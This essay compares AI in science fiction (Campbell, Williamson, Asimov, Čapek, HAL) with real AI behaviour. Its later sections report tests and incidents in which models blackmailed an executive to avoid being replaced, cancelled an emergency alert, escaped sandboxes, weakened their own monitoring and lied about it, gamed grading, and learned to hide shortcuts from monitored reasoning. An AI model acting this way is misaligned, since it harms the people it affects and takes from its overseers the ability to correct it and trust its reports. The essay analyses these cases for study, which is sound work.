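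So a writer may be able to forecast who wins without knowing how they will win. The limit mostly affects scenes in which a superhuman machine explains its plans, and hardly affects stories about machines of roughly human intelligence, such as HAL. Brown avoided the problem in "Answer" by giving his galaxy-spanning computer a single line. Vinge himself forecast when greater minds would arrive. He wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and that forecast is still open.

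### The charge that fear of AI comes from fiction

In recent years critics have made the same complaint about people who warn about AI, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, saying that their fears come from films and pulp magazines. Will Douglas Heaven made a version of this argument in MIT Technology Review in 2025, in "Open the pod bay doors, Claude", a title that replaces HAL with an Anthropic model.

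West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) traces fears of AI back at least to a minor Arthur C. Clarke story of 1965. In stories of this type, a sufficiently complex system suddenly becomes superintelligent, vengeful, and driven to dominate and survive. The post attributes the idea to "equal parts anthropomorphism and narrative necessity", and says that rich and powerful people now believe it.

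Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) has better evidence, because it compares two popular stories about AI with transcripts of the tests behind them. In one, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, tricked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. The model did make up the excuse, but the researchers had told it to hire someone, given it an account, a false name and a credit card, and prompted it when it lost track of the job.

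Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner and pioneer of neural networks, told the other story to a London audience. He said a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it did not want to be shut down. In the transcripts, the testers had ordered the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, told it that nothing else mattered, and shown it a way to copy itself.

These are good reasons to distrust the retellings but weaker reasons to dismiss the fear, because Williamson's robots are also following an order. Quanta Magazine concluded that people need not fear that AI systems will trick or destroy them to avoid being shut down, but it made a large exception: "Unless, of course, we tell them to."

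An idea can come from fiction and still be true, as the stories about space travel showed. Someone whose only reason to expect a machine revolt is a film has no good reason to expect one, but that doesn't show that machines won't revolt. The West Coast Stat Views post traces hopes of an AI golden age to the same fiction, so knowing the origin of these ideas doesn't help anyone decide whether to expect the golden age, the catastrophe or neither. The question has to be "argued in its own right", as in Yudkowsky's rule for Vinge's characters.

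People also debate whether an AI would try to preserve itself without mentioning stories. When Quanta Magazine asked Hinton whether Claude has a survival instinct, he replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, answered that people don't behave this way, since someone sent to fetch coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the world's resources. Either of them could be right, regardless of what Clarke published in 1965.

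The fear is also common among people who know the technology well. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He has plenty of evidence to go on besides any films he may have seen.

Stories about AI might even be part of the danger. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic traced Claude's bad behaviour in a test to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Mitchell, who doubts that AI systems want anything, warned that a system with access to a person's bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it were only playing a role.

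## The view that science fiction describes the present

Clarke and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether science fiction helps people foresee the future, but both judged it by that standard. Many science fiction writers reject the standard because they think a story set in the future is really about its author's own time. On this view, counting a story's hits and misses is a poor way to judge it, because it isn't meant as a forecast.

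The best-known statement of the view is in Ursula K. Le Guin's 1976 introduction to *The Left Hand of Darkness*, her 1969 novel about a planet of androgynous people.

### Le Guin's thought experiments

Le Guin started with extrapolation, in which a writer intensifies a present trend and extends it into the future. She compared this to feeding mice huge doses of a food additive to find out what small doses will do to people over many years. She said that the mice nearly always get cancer, and that strictly extrapolative stories nearly always end somewhere between the loss of human liberty and the end of life on Earth. She accepted that science fiction contains some extrapolation, but thought it was too simple to satisfy an imaginative writer or reader.

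Le Guin suggested reading her novel, "and a lot of other science fiction", as a thought experiment, in which the writer supposes something and sees what happens. Mary Shelley supposed that a young doctor makes a human being in his laboratory. Philip K. Dick supposed that the Allies lost the Second World War, which can't be a forecast because the war was over when he wrote. Le Guin borrowed the term from physicists such as Erwin Schrödinger, who used thought experiments to describe the world as it is. "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive", she concluded, and she left forecasting to prophets, clairvoyants and the Rand Corporation. Her androgynous characters were meant to show that people are already androgynous in some ways, not to predict that they would be in a thousand years.

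By Le Guin's reasoning, a story about a thinking machine describes the people and machines its author already knew. But she moved from "a lot of" science fiction to science fiction in general without giving a reason, and what is true of her novel may not be true of a magazine story about robots.

### Asimov's disavowal

People often asked Isaac Asimov about his successful predictions, and he usually played them down. In an essay reprinted in *Gold*, he called it a "general myth" that science fiction writers exist mainly to make predictions that come true.

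Isaac Asimov liked to use his story *Everest* (1953) to show how bad he was at prediction. He wrote it in one sitting on April 7, 1953. In the story, climbers have failed to reach the summit for forty years, so a plane drops a man there by parachute. The man survives a two-week blizzard and reports that Martians live on the summit and would stop anyone who tried to climb the mountain. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top on May 29. The story came out in a December issue, under a line that read "Everest has been climbed twice".

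The forecast in "Everest" had already failed when the magazine went on sale. The story works better as a description of 1953. Its Martians are watching humanity because it has atomic power and will soon have rockets, and many people were worried about the same things that year.

Big Issue's *These are all the times sci-fi writers predicted the future* concludes from this story that Asimov "entirely disavowed" any gift of prophecy, but he made some exceptions. In the *Gold* essay he recalled a letter from a man at a computer company, congratulating him on foreseeing a fault in memory chips. In *The Caves of Steel* (1953), someone kills a robot by exposing its brain to alpha particles. In 1977 engineers found that alpha particles from the chips' own packaging were corrupting computer memory. Asimov replied that he had just been lucky. He had needed a second murder for the plot, did not want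 to kill a human, and looked for a method that sounded like science fiction.

In the same essay, though, Asimov was proud of having suggested in 1966 that the universe began from nothing. He also praised H. G. Wells for suggesting in 1896 that oxygen might have two kinds of atom, one slightly heavier, seventeen years before a chemist proposed the idea of isotopes. Both guesses appeared in non-fiction. Asimov seems to have given credit for guesses that someone had reasoned towards, but not for plot devices that happened to be accurate.

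Editors disagreed about this too. In *One Crystal Ball, Slightly Used*, an editorial for *Analog*, Schmidt (1999) described the stories as "trial runs" that might help people decide which futures to steer towards and which to avoid. John Campbell, who edited the same magazine when it was called *Astounding*, seems to have taken prediction more seriously. According to Asimov's Science Fiction (2026), he wrote a 1949 editorial, "Science Fiction Prophecy", about the methods writers use to try to predict the future. Campbell wrote two of the twelve works, so Le Guin's view doesn't represent all of their authors.

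### Robots as workers, computers as government offices

Le Guin's approach is most useful for details that make little sense as engineering. In Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), a corporation mass-produces tireless artificial workers that look like people, although a machine built for a single job would surely be cheaper. Their appearance is puzzling if the play is a forecast, but makes sense if it is about labour. The Czech word *robota* means drudgery or servitude, according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, and Čapek was writing three years after the Russian Revolution, when a workers' revolt was a much more familiar idea than a thinking machine.

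Čapek encouraged this reading. After George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton joined a public discussion of the play in London, he complained that critics paid too much attention to one of his devices, and said he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". A century later, *Prove You're Not a Robot*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, connects the play with people's urge to use mechanical figures as metaphors for themselves.

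But Čapek also told a London magazine that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands". Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, links the play to Čapek's horror at the mechanical and chemical weapons of the First World War. In that sense he was describing the recent past, but he phrased his remark as a general statement about inventions, and it applies to later ones just as well as to poison gas.

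The computers in 1950s stories also closely resemble the ones their writers knew. Usually a single enormous machine belongs to a government or to everybody, and people bring it their questions. Brown's "Answer" has a computer of this kind, and so does Asimov's "Franchise" (1955), in which Multivac questions a single voter and works out the result of an American election. Asimov modelled the name on Univac, the first general-purpose computer on the market. Its makers built it for the US Census Bureau, as the historian Jill Lepore points out in Aventine's *The Uncertainty Boom* (2026), and census officials had been counting people with tabulating machines since the 1890s. To most people in the 1950s, a computer was a machine that large offices used to process them. A writer who made that machine bigger and cleverer would arrive at Multivac, but probably not at a telephone with a computer in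 it. Schmidt noted that almost the entire field missed small, cheap computers.

Schmidt found the same habit in a sincere forecast. In 1950 Waldemar Kaempffert, science editor of the New York Times, described the year 2000 for *Popular Mechanics*. He was right about frozen food and microwave ovens. But his automated factory ran on punched paper tape, and its few remaining staff replaced burnt-out vacuum tubes, although the transistor had been invented three years earlier. Housewives still did all the cleaning, using a hose. Schmidt summed up the social side of the forecast as "Just Like Now, But Even More So". This makes Le Guin's contrast between novelists and futurologists less convincing, because Kaempffert was trying to predict the future but largely described 1950.

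Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" is harder to explain as a picture of its time. When it came out in 1946, the world had only a handful of computers, and none of them was in a home. Leinster may have been describing the radio set and the telephone exchange, but a critic can explain any story this way by choosing, in hindsight, whichever part of the author's present fits it.

### Lepore on misreading

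In August 2026 Jill Lepore, who teaches at Harvard, published *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*. The "artificial state" is her name for rule by corporate-owned machines without the consent of the governed. In a radio interview, NSPR's *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book* (2026), she said that science fiction has told a "parable of the artificial state" since the 1860s, and that in some versions people defeat it.

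Lepore argues that the people now building the artificial state read a lot of science fiction but misread it. *Rule by automation* (Szalai, 2026), a review of her book, quotes her charge that they are "reading cautionary tales as instruction manuals". Her main example is Elon Musk, who has called Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* the book that influenced him most. Lepore reads it as an attack on imperialism, the very rich and unregulated capitalism. She thinks many powerful people in technology instead found in it a fantasy of machines deciding how everyone should live, according to *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'* (Simon, 2026).

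In *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong* (Kane, 2026), Lepore was asked what these readers miss, and she said that Ted Chiang "had it right". Chiang had argued in a 2017 article that technology executives who imagine a superintelligent AI pursuing its goal at any cost are picturing a company much like their own. This is close to Le Guin's view, because it treats the monstrous machine as a description of the corporation.

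Yet Lepore can't hold that the stories are only about their own time. A tale is cautionary only if it shows what will follow when people do a certain thing. If Forster's "The Machine Stops" were purely about 1909, nobody could blame a reader in 2026 for ignoring it. Lepore told Kane that she finds some of the stories "terrifyingly prescient", with Forster's as her favourite, so she evidently treats them as forecasts of a conditional kind. (She also writes that nobody should trust historians to make predictions.)

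It is also hard to tell a misreading from a disagreement. Someone could understand that Adams was making fun of the rich and still like the idea of the computers. Szalai wonders whether Musk doesn't care, and whether better reading skills would save anyone. Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, is closer to Lepore and finds it hard to understand how anyone who had read the stories properly could see *The Terminator* as something to aspire to.

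### The claims inside a thought experiment

Le Guin's method has two parts, "let's say" and "see what happens". The writer can suppose anything without predicting it. Shelley, for example, was not forecasting that a doctor would build a person. The writer has less freedom in the second part, because readers have to find it believable. This part makes a conditional claim about what would follow from the supposition, which anybody can check once someone builds the machine in the story.

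Physicists test their own thought experiments against evidence, and nobody accuses them of misunderstanding what a thought experiment is for. In 1935 Albert Einstein and two colleagues devised a thought experiment about a pair of separated particles. From the 1970s onward other physicists carried out versions of it in laboratories, and the results went against Einstein.

Robert Heinlein's "Solution Unsatisfactory" is a good example from fiction, written in December 1940, before the United States had decided to build an atomic bomb. Heinlein imagined a radioactive weapon and worked out what governments would do with it. In the story, Stephen Webb writes in Big Issue, the Americans secretly develop the weapon with the help of scientists who have fled Nazi Europe, end the war by dropping it on a city, and then face an arms race with the Soviet Union. The city was Berlin and the weapon was radioactive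 dust rather than a bomb, so Heinlein was partly wrong about the weapon but largely right about what people would do with it. Asimov thought this second kind of prediction was the kind that mattered, and wrote in a 1965 essay that the important thing to foresee was the parking problem, not the car.

No country had a weapon like the one in Heinlein's story in 1940, but the story does describe how governments behave, and they went on behaving that way. This suggests that describing the present and forecasting the future are less opposed than Le Guin thought. A writer who describes people accurately has also forecast how they will treat a new machine, unless they change before it arrives, as Kaempffert's housewives did.

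If science fiction describes the present, a story's claims about lasting habits, such as deferring to authority, should hold up better than its claims about hardware. In an experiment Finn mentions, people in a simulated drone strike had to decide whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and they were likely to change their decision if an AI disagreed. This result fits the assumption in many computer stories that people will accept the machine's answer, though people may be more careful when the lives are real.

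The main difficulty is deciding whether a real machine is similar enough to the fictional one. People can always cite the differences between a chatbot and HAL to defend a failed claim, or ignore them to celebrate a success. It helps to decide beforehand which of the fictional machine's features the plot needs. Williamson's plot, for example, doesn't depend on his robots being good at housework.

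### What would settle the disagreement

The three views lead to different expectations about the stories' mistakes. If Clarke was right, science fiction writers should have made fewer mistakes than other people who thought about the future at the time. If Yudkowsky and Bostrom are right, the mistakes should lean towards whatever makes a good plot. On Le Guin's view they should lean towards the writer's own period. Four of the disputed questions are about what the stories claim:

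- Were the stories right about what the machines would want? It would count in their favour if real systems carried an order further than their makers meant, or resisted being switched off, especially if the testers had not steered them into it. It would count against them if AI did harm mostly through ordinary mistakes.
- Were they right about how machines gain power? The best evidence is the record of how AI systems have obtained access to money, weapons and computer networks, and above all whether they took it or people gave it to them.
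- Were they right about the machines' place in society? Surveys and experiments can show whether people who use AI every day lose skills, defer to it or grow attached to it. Ideally these would compare them with similar people who don't use it.
- Were they right about how engineers would build the machines? This is the easiest to check, because the engineers have published a great deal about their methods. It is also where Le Guin's view gives most reason to expect failure.

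Another question is whether the stories were right more often than chance would explain. A contributor to Locus (2011) compared science fiction's successes to a broken clock showing the right time. The critic Gary Westfahl surveyed old predictions about the present, found most of them "wildly inaccurate", and traced the errors to seven fallacies. Neither point settles the question, since a writer who is usually wrong may still be right more often than everyone else. Webb chose his list of successes knowing how things had turned out, a weakness it shares with Muehlhauser's timeline. A fair count would include the misses and compare the result with how often predictions of similar difficulty come true. Forecasts like Kaempffert's could supply that base rate.

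Stories can help to cause what they describe, at least on a small scale. In 1948 *Astounding* printed a letter from a reader named Hoen, who reviewed the November 1949 issue as if he had already read it. Campbell, the magazine's editor, decided to make the letter come true and got five of the writers it named to supply stories. The only story missing was the one credited to Don A. Stuart, a pseudonym of Campbell's.

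This is much harder to show for AI, because nobody can see what engineers would have built if they had never read a novel. A founder who names a favourite book might have started the same company without it. Finn argues that stories also affect AI more directly, because language models learn from them what an AI is like. Researchers can test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with the stories and one without, and comparing how they behave.

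## What the machines want

The machine in John Campbell's "The Machine" ruins two civilisations without bearing anyone ill will. In many stories, as in Campbell's, the danger comes from the orders a machine follows, not from its feelings. In others, such as *R.U.R.*, the machines come to resent their masters. Developers have now seen enough AI systems misbehave to compare both ideas with what has happened.

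### Campbell's "The Machine"

*Astounding* printed the story in February 1935. Aliens on a distant planet built the Machine, but Campbell set the story on Earth in the early twenty-second century. The Machine has provided all the food and kept the weather warm since the 1950s, and most people spend their days lounging or playing games. The date was wrong, but the plot doesn't depend on it. A few people have taken up old skills as a hobby. Tal Mason, the main character, has just built a propeller plane and refined the fuel for it, but the Machine forbids him to fly it because it is dangerous and the Machine already supplies safe automatic air cars.

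Then the air cars and food dispensers stop working all over the world. The Machine announces that it is leaving, and explains why. Many thousands of years earlier, the aliens built it and ordered it to make their lives better. It took over their work, their economy and their government. Over many generations they forgot how to do anything for themselves and began to worship it as a god. The Machine decided that its help was no longer making life better, at least for the race as a whole, and left so that they would have to learn to manage alone. Then it came to Earth and wiped out disease, and the same decline began. It is odd that such a clever machine gave humans much the same help after seeing it ruin the aliens.

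The Machine says in its farewell speech that humanity will survive even if many individuals die, because the hobbyists know how to grow food. Most people turn savage as soon as they are cold and hungry, and some become cannibals. Mason's group escapes to an abandoned city in the north, repairs twentieth-century equipment and lives by farming. But after a few generations their descendants move back to the warm south, where food grows on the trees. They stop working and thinking, and begin to worship the memory of the Machine, which they call Gaht.

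Telltale Books' *The Machine* lists two sequels, "The Invaders" and "Rebellion", also from 1935. In the first, set three thousand years later, aliens land, enslave these idle people and breed them for strength or intelligence. In the second, after another three thousand years, some of the humans secretly breed cleverer ones, who force the aliens into exile on Venus. The Machine's plan to make people independent by leaving therefore failed, since they became independent only six thousand years later, after being enslaved and bred by much crueller masters.

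The first story makes several claims about what a powerful and helpful machine would do:

- Goals: it would keep following its makers' order for thousands of years and want nothing for itself. It would decide what the order meant, even against people's wishes. It would stop helping if it judged that its help did harm.
- Power: it would come to run the government and the economy as part of its job of improving people's lives.
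- Social role: people would lose the ability to look after themselves and come to worship the machine, and most of them would be helpless when it left.

### A similar order with the opposite ending

Twelve years later, in "With Folded Hands ...", Jack Williamson gave his machines a similar directive and had them stay for ever.

Underhill sells big, clumsy androids in the small town of Two Rivers. His own can lay the table only if he repeats the command slowly in the right tone. Walking home one day, he finds a new shop full of humanoids, small black robots that greet him by name, offer his wife a free trial and tell him it is time to wind up his business. The sign in the window, as printed in Astounding Science Fiction (1947), reads "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

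The humanoids charge nothing and are better than people at every job, so they soon replace the police and the bank tellers. They also forbid anything that might hurt someone. If people resist, the humanoids operate on their brains to make them happy. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, invented the humanoids. One of his earlier discoveries had led to a war that destroyed his planet, so he designed them so that people couldn't misuse them, which also means that he can't correct them. Sledge and Underhill try to destroy the humanoids' headquarters with a beam, but fail. The humanoids then operate on Sledge, who wakes up cheerful and believes that a brain tumour had made him oppose them. At the end of the story, Underhill sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

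Both endings are consistent with the machines' orders, which leave out almost everything that would decide between them. Neither set of orders specifies whether to count only the people now alive or their descendants as well. Suppose two machines are both trying to make people's lives better. Their help adds 10 points of well-being for the people now alive but takes 1 point from each later generation, because people forget how to manage without it. The machine that counts only the living calculates a gain of 10 and stays. The one that also counts the next twenty generations calculates a net loss of 10 and leaves.

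The orders also don't define harm. Campbell's Machine counts the loss of skill and purpose as harm, and accepts a huge number of deaths to reverse it. The humanoids count injury and unhappiness, so by their standards leaving would do great harm. Williamson's order also requires the humanoids both to obey people and to guard them but doesn't rank the two duties, and the humanoids stop obeying when someone wants to do something risky.

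So it would be a mistake to treat either ending as the expected result of the directive. Williamson's reasons for his were partly personal. He said in a 1991 interview that he wrote the story under the shadow of the atomic bomb, but that its feeling probably came from his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his frightened mother kept him in a crib for too long. The two stories share the more general claim that an order in ordinary words leaves the machine to settle most of what matters. People can test that claim by giving several real systems the same order and seeing whether they behave alike.

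### Revolt, deadlock and secrecy

Čapek's robots in *R.U.R.* start out obedient. They revolt after one of the factory's scientists makes some of them more like people, and they come to want to be the masters. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* points out that these robots are artificial organisms, not machines. This matters for a forecast because it is easy to believe that an artificial animal would hate captivity, but less obvious why a calculating machine would. Isaac Asimov called the fear of such revolts "the Frankenstein complex" and thought it came from ignorance and superstition.

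Asimov instead built the rules into his robots. He first stated his Three Laws of Robotics in full in "Runaround", published in the March 1942 *Astounding*. The First Law is that a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second is that it must obey people's orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third is that it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

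In the story, two engineers on Mercury will die unless they get selenium to repair their sun shields. They send a robot called Speedy to a nearby pool of it, but Speedy starts running round the pool in a huge circle, talking nonsense. There is some danger near the pool, and Speedy's makers had strengthened its Third Law because it was expensive. One of the engineers had also given the order casually, which weakened the Second. The order pulls Speedy towards the pool with the same force everywhere, while the danger pushes it away more strongly the closer it gets, so Speedy is stuck at the distance where the two are equal. The engineers put acid in its path, but it only settles into a different route. Finally one of them walks out into the deadly heat, and Speedy comes to rescue him because the First Law overrides the other two.

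Speedy follows both laws as his makers intended, and the fault lies in how strongly they weighted each one. Williamson found a different weakness. The Libertarian Futurist Society's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* describes his story as a look at Asimov's own robots from another angle, not a return to hostile ones. The First Law forbids a robot to stand by while someone comes to harm, and it outranks obedience. A robot that followed this law strictly enough would behave much like one of Williamson's humanoids.

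HAL has conflicting orders too, though *2001* leaves its motives unclear. The blog post *Claude is HAL* summarises the explanation in Clarke's sequel. HAL's basic purpose was to process information without distorting or concealing it, but it also had secret instructions to complete the mission alone if necessary, and it had to hide them from the crew. With the crew dead, HAL could complete the mission and would have nobody left to hide anything from. On this account HAL, unlike Speedy, finds a way to satisfy all its orders.

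### Comparing fictional machines with a real model

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) is the one large attempt to compare the choices of fictional machines with those of a real system. It used a large language model to list 824 works, most of them science fiction, in which a robot or AI makes an important decision. The model recalled each decision from memory, turned it into a question and added other actions the machine could have taken, producing 9,056 questions. For the main test, three people judged 264 possible answers to 51 of the questions, drawn from *2001*, *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and Nick Bostrom's non-fiction book *Superintelligence*.

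On the 189 answers the judges agreed about, they approved of only 21.2% of the decisions the fictional machines actually made. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the judges about which answers were desirable 79.4% of the time. When it had a written list of rules to check each answer against, its best score was 95.8%. One of the lists that achieved this was Asimov's Three Laws, amended once by a model. But when the researchers told Gemini to swap its ideas of good and bad, agreement fell to 45.0% with the amended laws, compared with 70.9% with Asimov's original wording.

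The researchers scored the fictional machines on what they did, and Gemini on whether it could tell good actions from bad. A villain might also be able to tell them apart, so these figures don't show that real models behave better than fictional ones. Gemini may also have remembered the stories, though the researchers removed the characters' names.

The researchers also had a model label the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works. The most common was misinterpretation of directives, at 14.8%, followed by utilitarian calculation, in which a machine sacrifices some people for a larger total benefit, at 14.6%. Conflicting goals accounted for 11.9% and self-preservation for only 5.1%, while hatred did not make the top ten. This suggests that vengeful robots are less common in science fiction than people think, and that Williamson is more typical of the genre than Čapek.

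The labels are not very reliable, though. Sermanet and colleagues admit that their questions misdescribe Skynet, the computer in *The Terminator*. Skynet attacks because it sees humans as a threat to itself, but in the model's description it attacks because it has reasoned that this will save the planet. Such an error mislabels self-preservation as bad reasoning, and if such errors are common, the 5.1% figure for self-preservation is too low.

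Sermanet and colleagues concluded from this that science fiction's favourite plot, in which a machine misreads its instructions, does not match modern AI. Their example was a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into them. Gemini immediately identified this as an outcome nobody wants. The researchers argued that a machine stupid enough to misunderstand such an order is unlikely ever to become powerful, and that this counts against the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

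Current models probably understand what people mean, but Bostrom's thesis is about what a machine pursues. A machine could know exactly what its makers meant and still do something else. The humanoids, for example, seem to know that Sledge wants them to stop, but they carry on.

### Anthropic's tests of sixteen models

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested what AI models do when they can act. Simon Willison describes the test's design in *Agentic Misalignment*. The title refers to AI agents acting against what their makers or users intend.

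In the main scenario, the model handles all the email of an invented company, Summit Bridge. It reads emails showing that the company will soon shut it down and replace it with a model with different goals, and that the executive in charge of this is having an affair. In some versions, the researchers gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests. Each model then had the chance to blackmail the executive. A second scenario tested whether a model would leak secrets to a competitor.

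In the third scenario, the executive is trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and an automatic alert is about to call the emergency services. The model can let him die by cancelling the alert. As a control, the researchers ran a version in which the model had no reason to let him die, and they excluded any model that cancelled the alert more than 1% of the time in that version.

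They tested sixteen models, and at least some of the time models from every developer chose blackmail or something similar. The charts that Willison reproduces give these rates, each from 100 runs, for the five models that appear in both:

| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Cancelled the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
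| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

The Gemini result is hard to reconcile with the optimism of *SciFi-Benchmark*, which found an earlier Gemini model good at recognising decent behaviour. The newer model chose blackmail in nearly every run. The tests were different, so this doesn't prove that the newer model knew blackmail was wrong, but it suggests that a model's judgements about stories are a poor guide to how it will behave.

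Models with the same instructions also behaved very differently. In the server-room test, Claude Sonnet 3.6 cancelled the alert in 93% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 22%, GPT-4.5 in 7% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. Campbell and Williamson had sent two machines with similar orders to opposite endings, and this is the same thing on a small scale. The order to promote American interests did not determine what a model would do, and its training evidently made a great difference. (*Claude is HAL* says that the more advanced models were more likely to do harm, but these figures don't fit that, since Sonnet 3.6 was older than Sonnet 4.)

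The models' motives are harder to determine. In the server-room test they faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict of goals, so the rates don't show whether they acted to survive or to finish the job. In one of the rare runs in which GPT-4.5 cancelled the alert, it wrote in its reasoning that this would secure "continued American-focused AI guidance". That sounds more like HAL protecting its mission than like a robot that hates its masters. It also fits Geoffrey Hinton's argument that a machine will try to survive because it can't achieve its goals otherwise.

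The scenarios were very artificial. Anthropic had deliberately closed off every harmless way for the models to achieve their goals, and said that models usually preferred ethical methods when they were available. It also suggested that the prompts might have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses the affair because it assumes such a detail must be there for a reason. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it had stated that the situation was real than when it had stated that it was a test, and one would expect the opposite from a model that was only playing along. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

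*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misbehaviour mostly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, so when the model had tools and could act, it seems to have fallen back on habits from pretraining, some perhaps learned from science fiction. The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations. Across three tests, its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

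The fictional directives may fail for a related reason. The humanoids receive the order to "guard men from harm" without an explanation of why anyone wanted it.

### Agents that misbehaved without being tempted

The cases that OpenAI published in 2026 are better evidence than these scenarios, because researchers did not invent the situations. By October 16 the company had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's October 2026 article "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...".

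Some reported incidents with AI agents resemble film plots. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) summarises an August report from OpenAI. During internal tests, agents escaped from restricted environments, worked with other agents and broke into the company's own systems, and in some cases they tried to conceal their actions. In July, OpenAI's agents had also breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

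The explanations are much more mundane. Anthropic reported similar incidents, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* says both companies mainly blamed small operational mistakes that had given the agents internet access, and some tasks so hard, or even impossible, that the agents resorted to cheating. These agents broke the rules, whereas Asimov's Speedy ran in circles when it had an order it could not safely carry out.

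The agents used their freedom to keep working on their tasks, which is the best evidence against the idea that they wanted it. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had traced OpenAI's agents to outside websites. On a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, the agents made close to 30 edits, leaving links to help each other with their tasks. On simple text-sharing sites they exchanged more than 100 messages, some of them to coordinate work on a problem about cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents trying to get away from their makers would probably have used the opportunity differently.

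The same goes for hatred, which should show up as harm that does nothing for the task. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation group METR, leaves out every test designed to bring out misbehaviour. It still includes more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated, and 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes happened in real use. The cheating is little evidence of hatred, since students who cheat in an exam rarely do it because they hate the examiner.

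All this evidence is limited because people can only publish the cases they catch. An agent with a hidden goal of its own might do its assigned work carefully and never be caught. The companies also have an interest in calling a break-in a side effect of a hard task.

Two later cases fit the innocent explanation less well. ABC News reported in October 2026, in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring", that two agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. This closely resembles Williamson's plot, in which a machine reads far more authority into an ordinary order than anyone intended. But one of the agents then falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but also that the company had no satisfying explanation.

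Over-persistence by itself doesn't explain the lie, though training might. Google's "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (October 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had in effect taught it to keep quiet about them. Nobody knows whether anything similar happened to OpenAI's agent, but the Google case shows that a model can learn to conceal things without being hostile to its makers.

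The same Google document reports a more encouraging result for a finished model. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, so not every capable model weakens the monitors when it gets the chance. In rare cases during training, though, Gemini had tried to game its grading, which is a smaller version of the cheating in METR's catalogue.

Excessive pursuit of a task therefore fits the published cases much better than hatred or a wish for freedom. "Over-literal" doesn't quite describe the behaviour, because an over-literal machine, like the paperclip maker, does exactly what the words say and misses the point. An agent that cheats usually breaks both the instructions and the intention behind them, and if it hides what it did, that is some evidence that it could tell people would object. The humanoids are a better match than the paperclip maker because they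 know what people want and overrule it, but they advertise their purpose on the shop window, so HAL is the closest match for concealment.

*R.U.R.* has fared worst so far, at least as a forecast about machines, because resentment isn't needed to explain any of these cases. But Čapek's robots revolt only after a scientist gives them something like a human temperament, and whether training a model on human writing does the same is debatable, so his narrower claim that such machines would revolt is still open.

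Campbell did better. He claimed that a machine would act on its makers' orders and not on wishes of its own. Most of the cases so far support this, although the agents' orders covered a single task and his Machine's lasted for thousands of years. He also claimed that a machine would decide for itself what its orders allowed, and the two agents that weakened their own monitoring are the clearest evidence for this. His third claim, that a machine would stop helping people for their own good, is still open. The misbehaving agents had the opposite fault of going too far to get their work done, and nobody has yet built a machine that runs a whole society and could abandon it.

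## How the machines gain power

Campbell's Machine came to run a society as part of its job of improving people's lives, but Campbell hardly described how that happened. Other writers built their plots around how machines gain power. A machine gets power over people in a few seconds in Fredric Brown's "Answer", while the machines in Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" gain it so quietly that the head of the world government doesn't notice.

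### Brown's "Answer"

Brown's *Answer* (1954) is less than 300 words long. Dwar Ev solders the final connection with gold in a ceremony televised to trillions of people. He then throws a switch that joins the computers of all 96 billion populated planets in the universe into one machine with the knowledge of all the galaxies. His colleague Dwar Reyn has the honour of asking the first question. He asks whether there is a God, which no single machine has been able to answer.

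"Yes, now there is a God," the machine replies at once. Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

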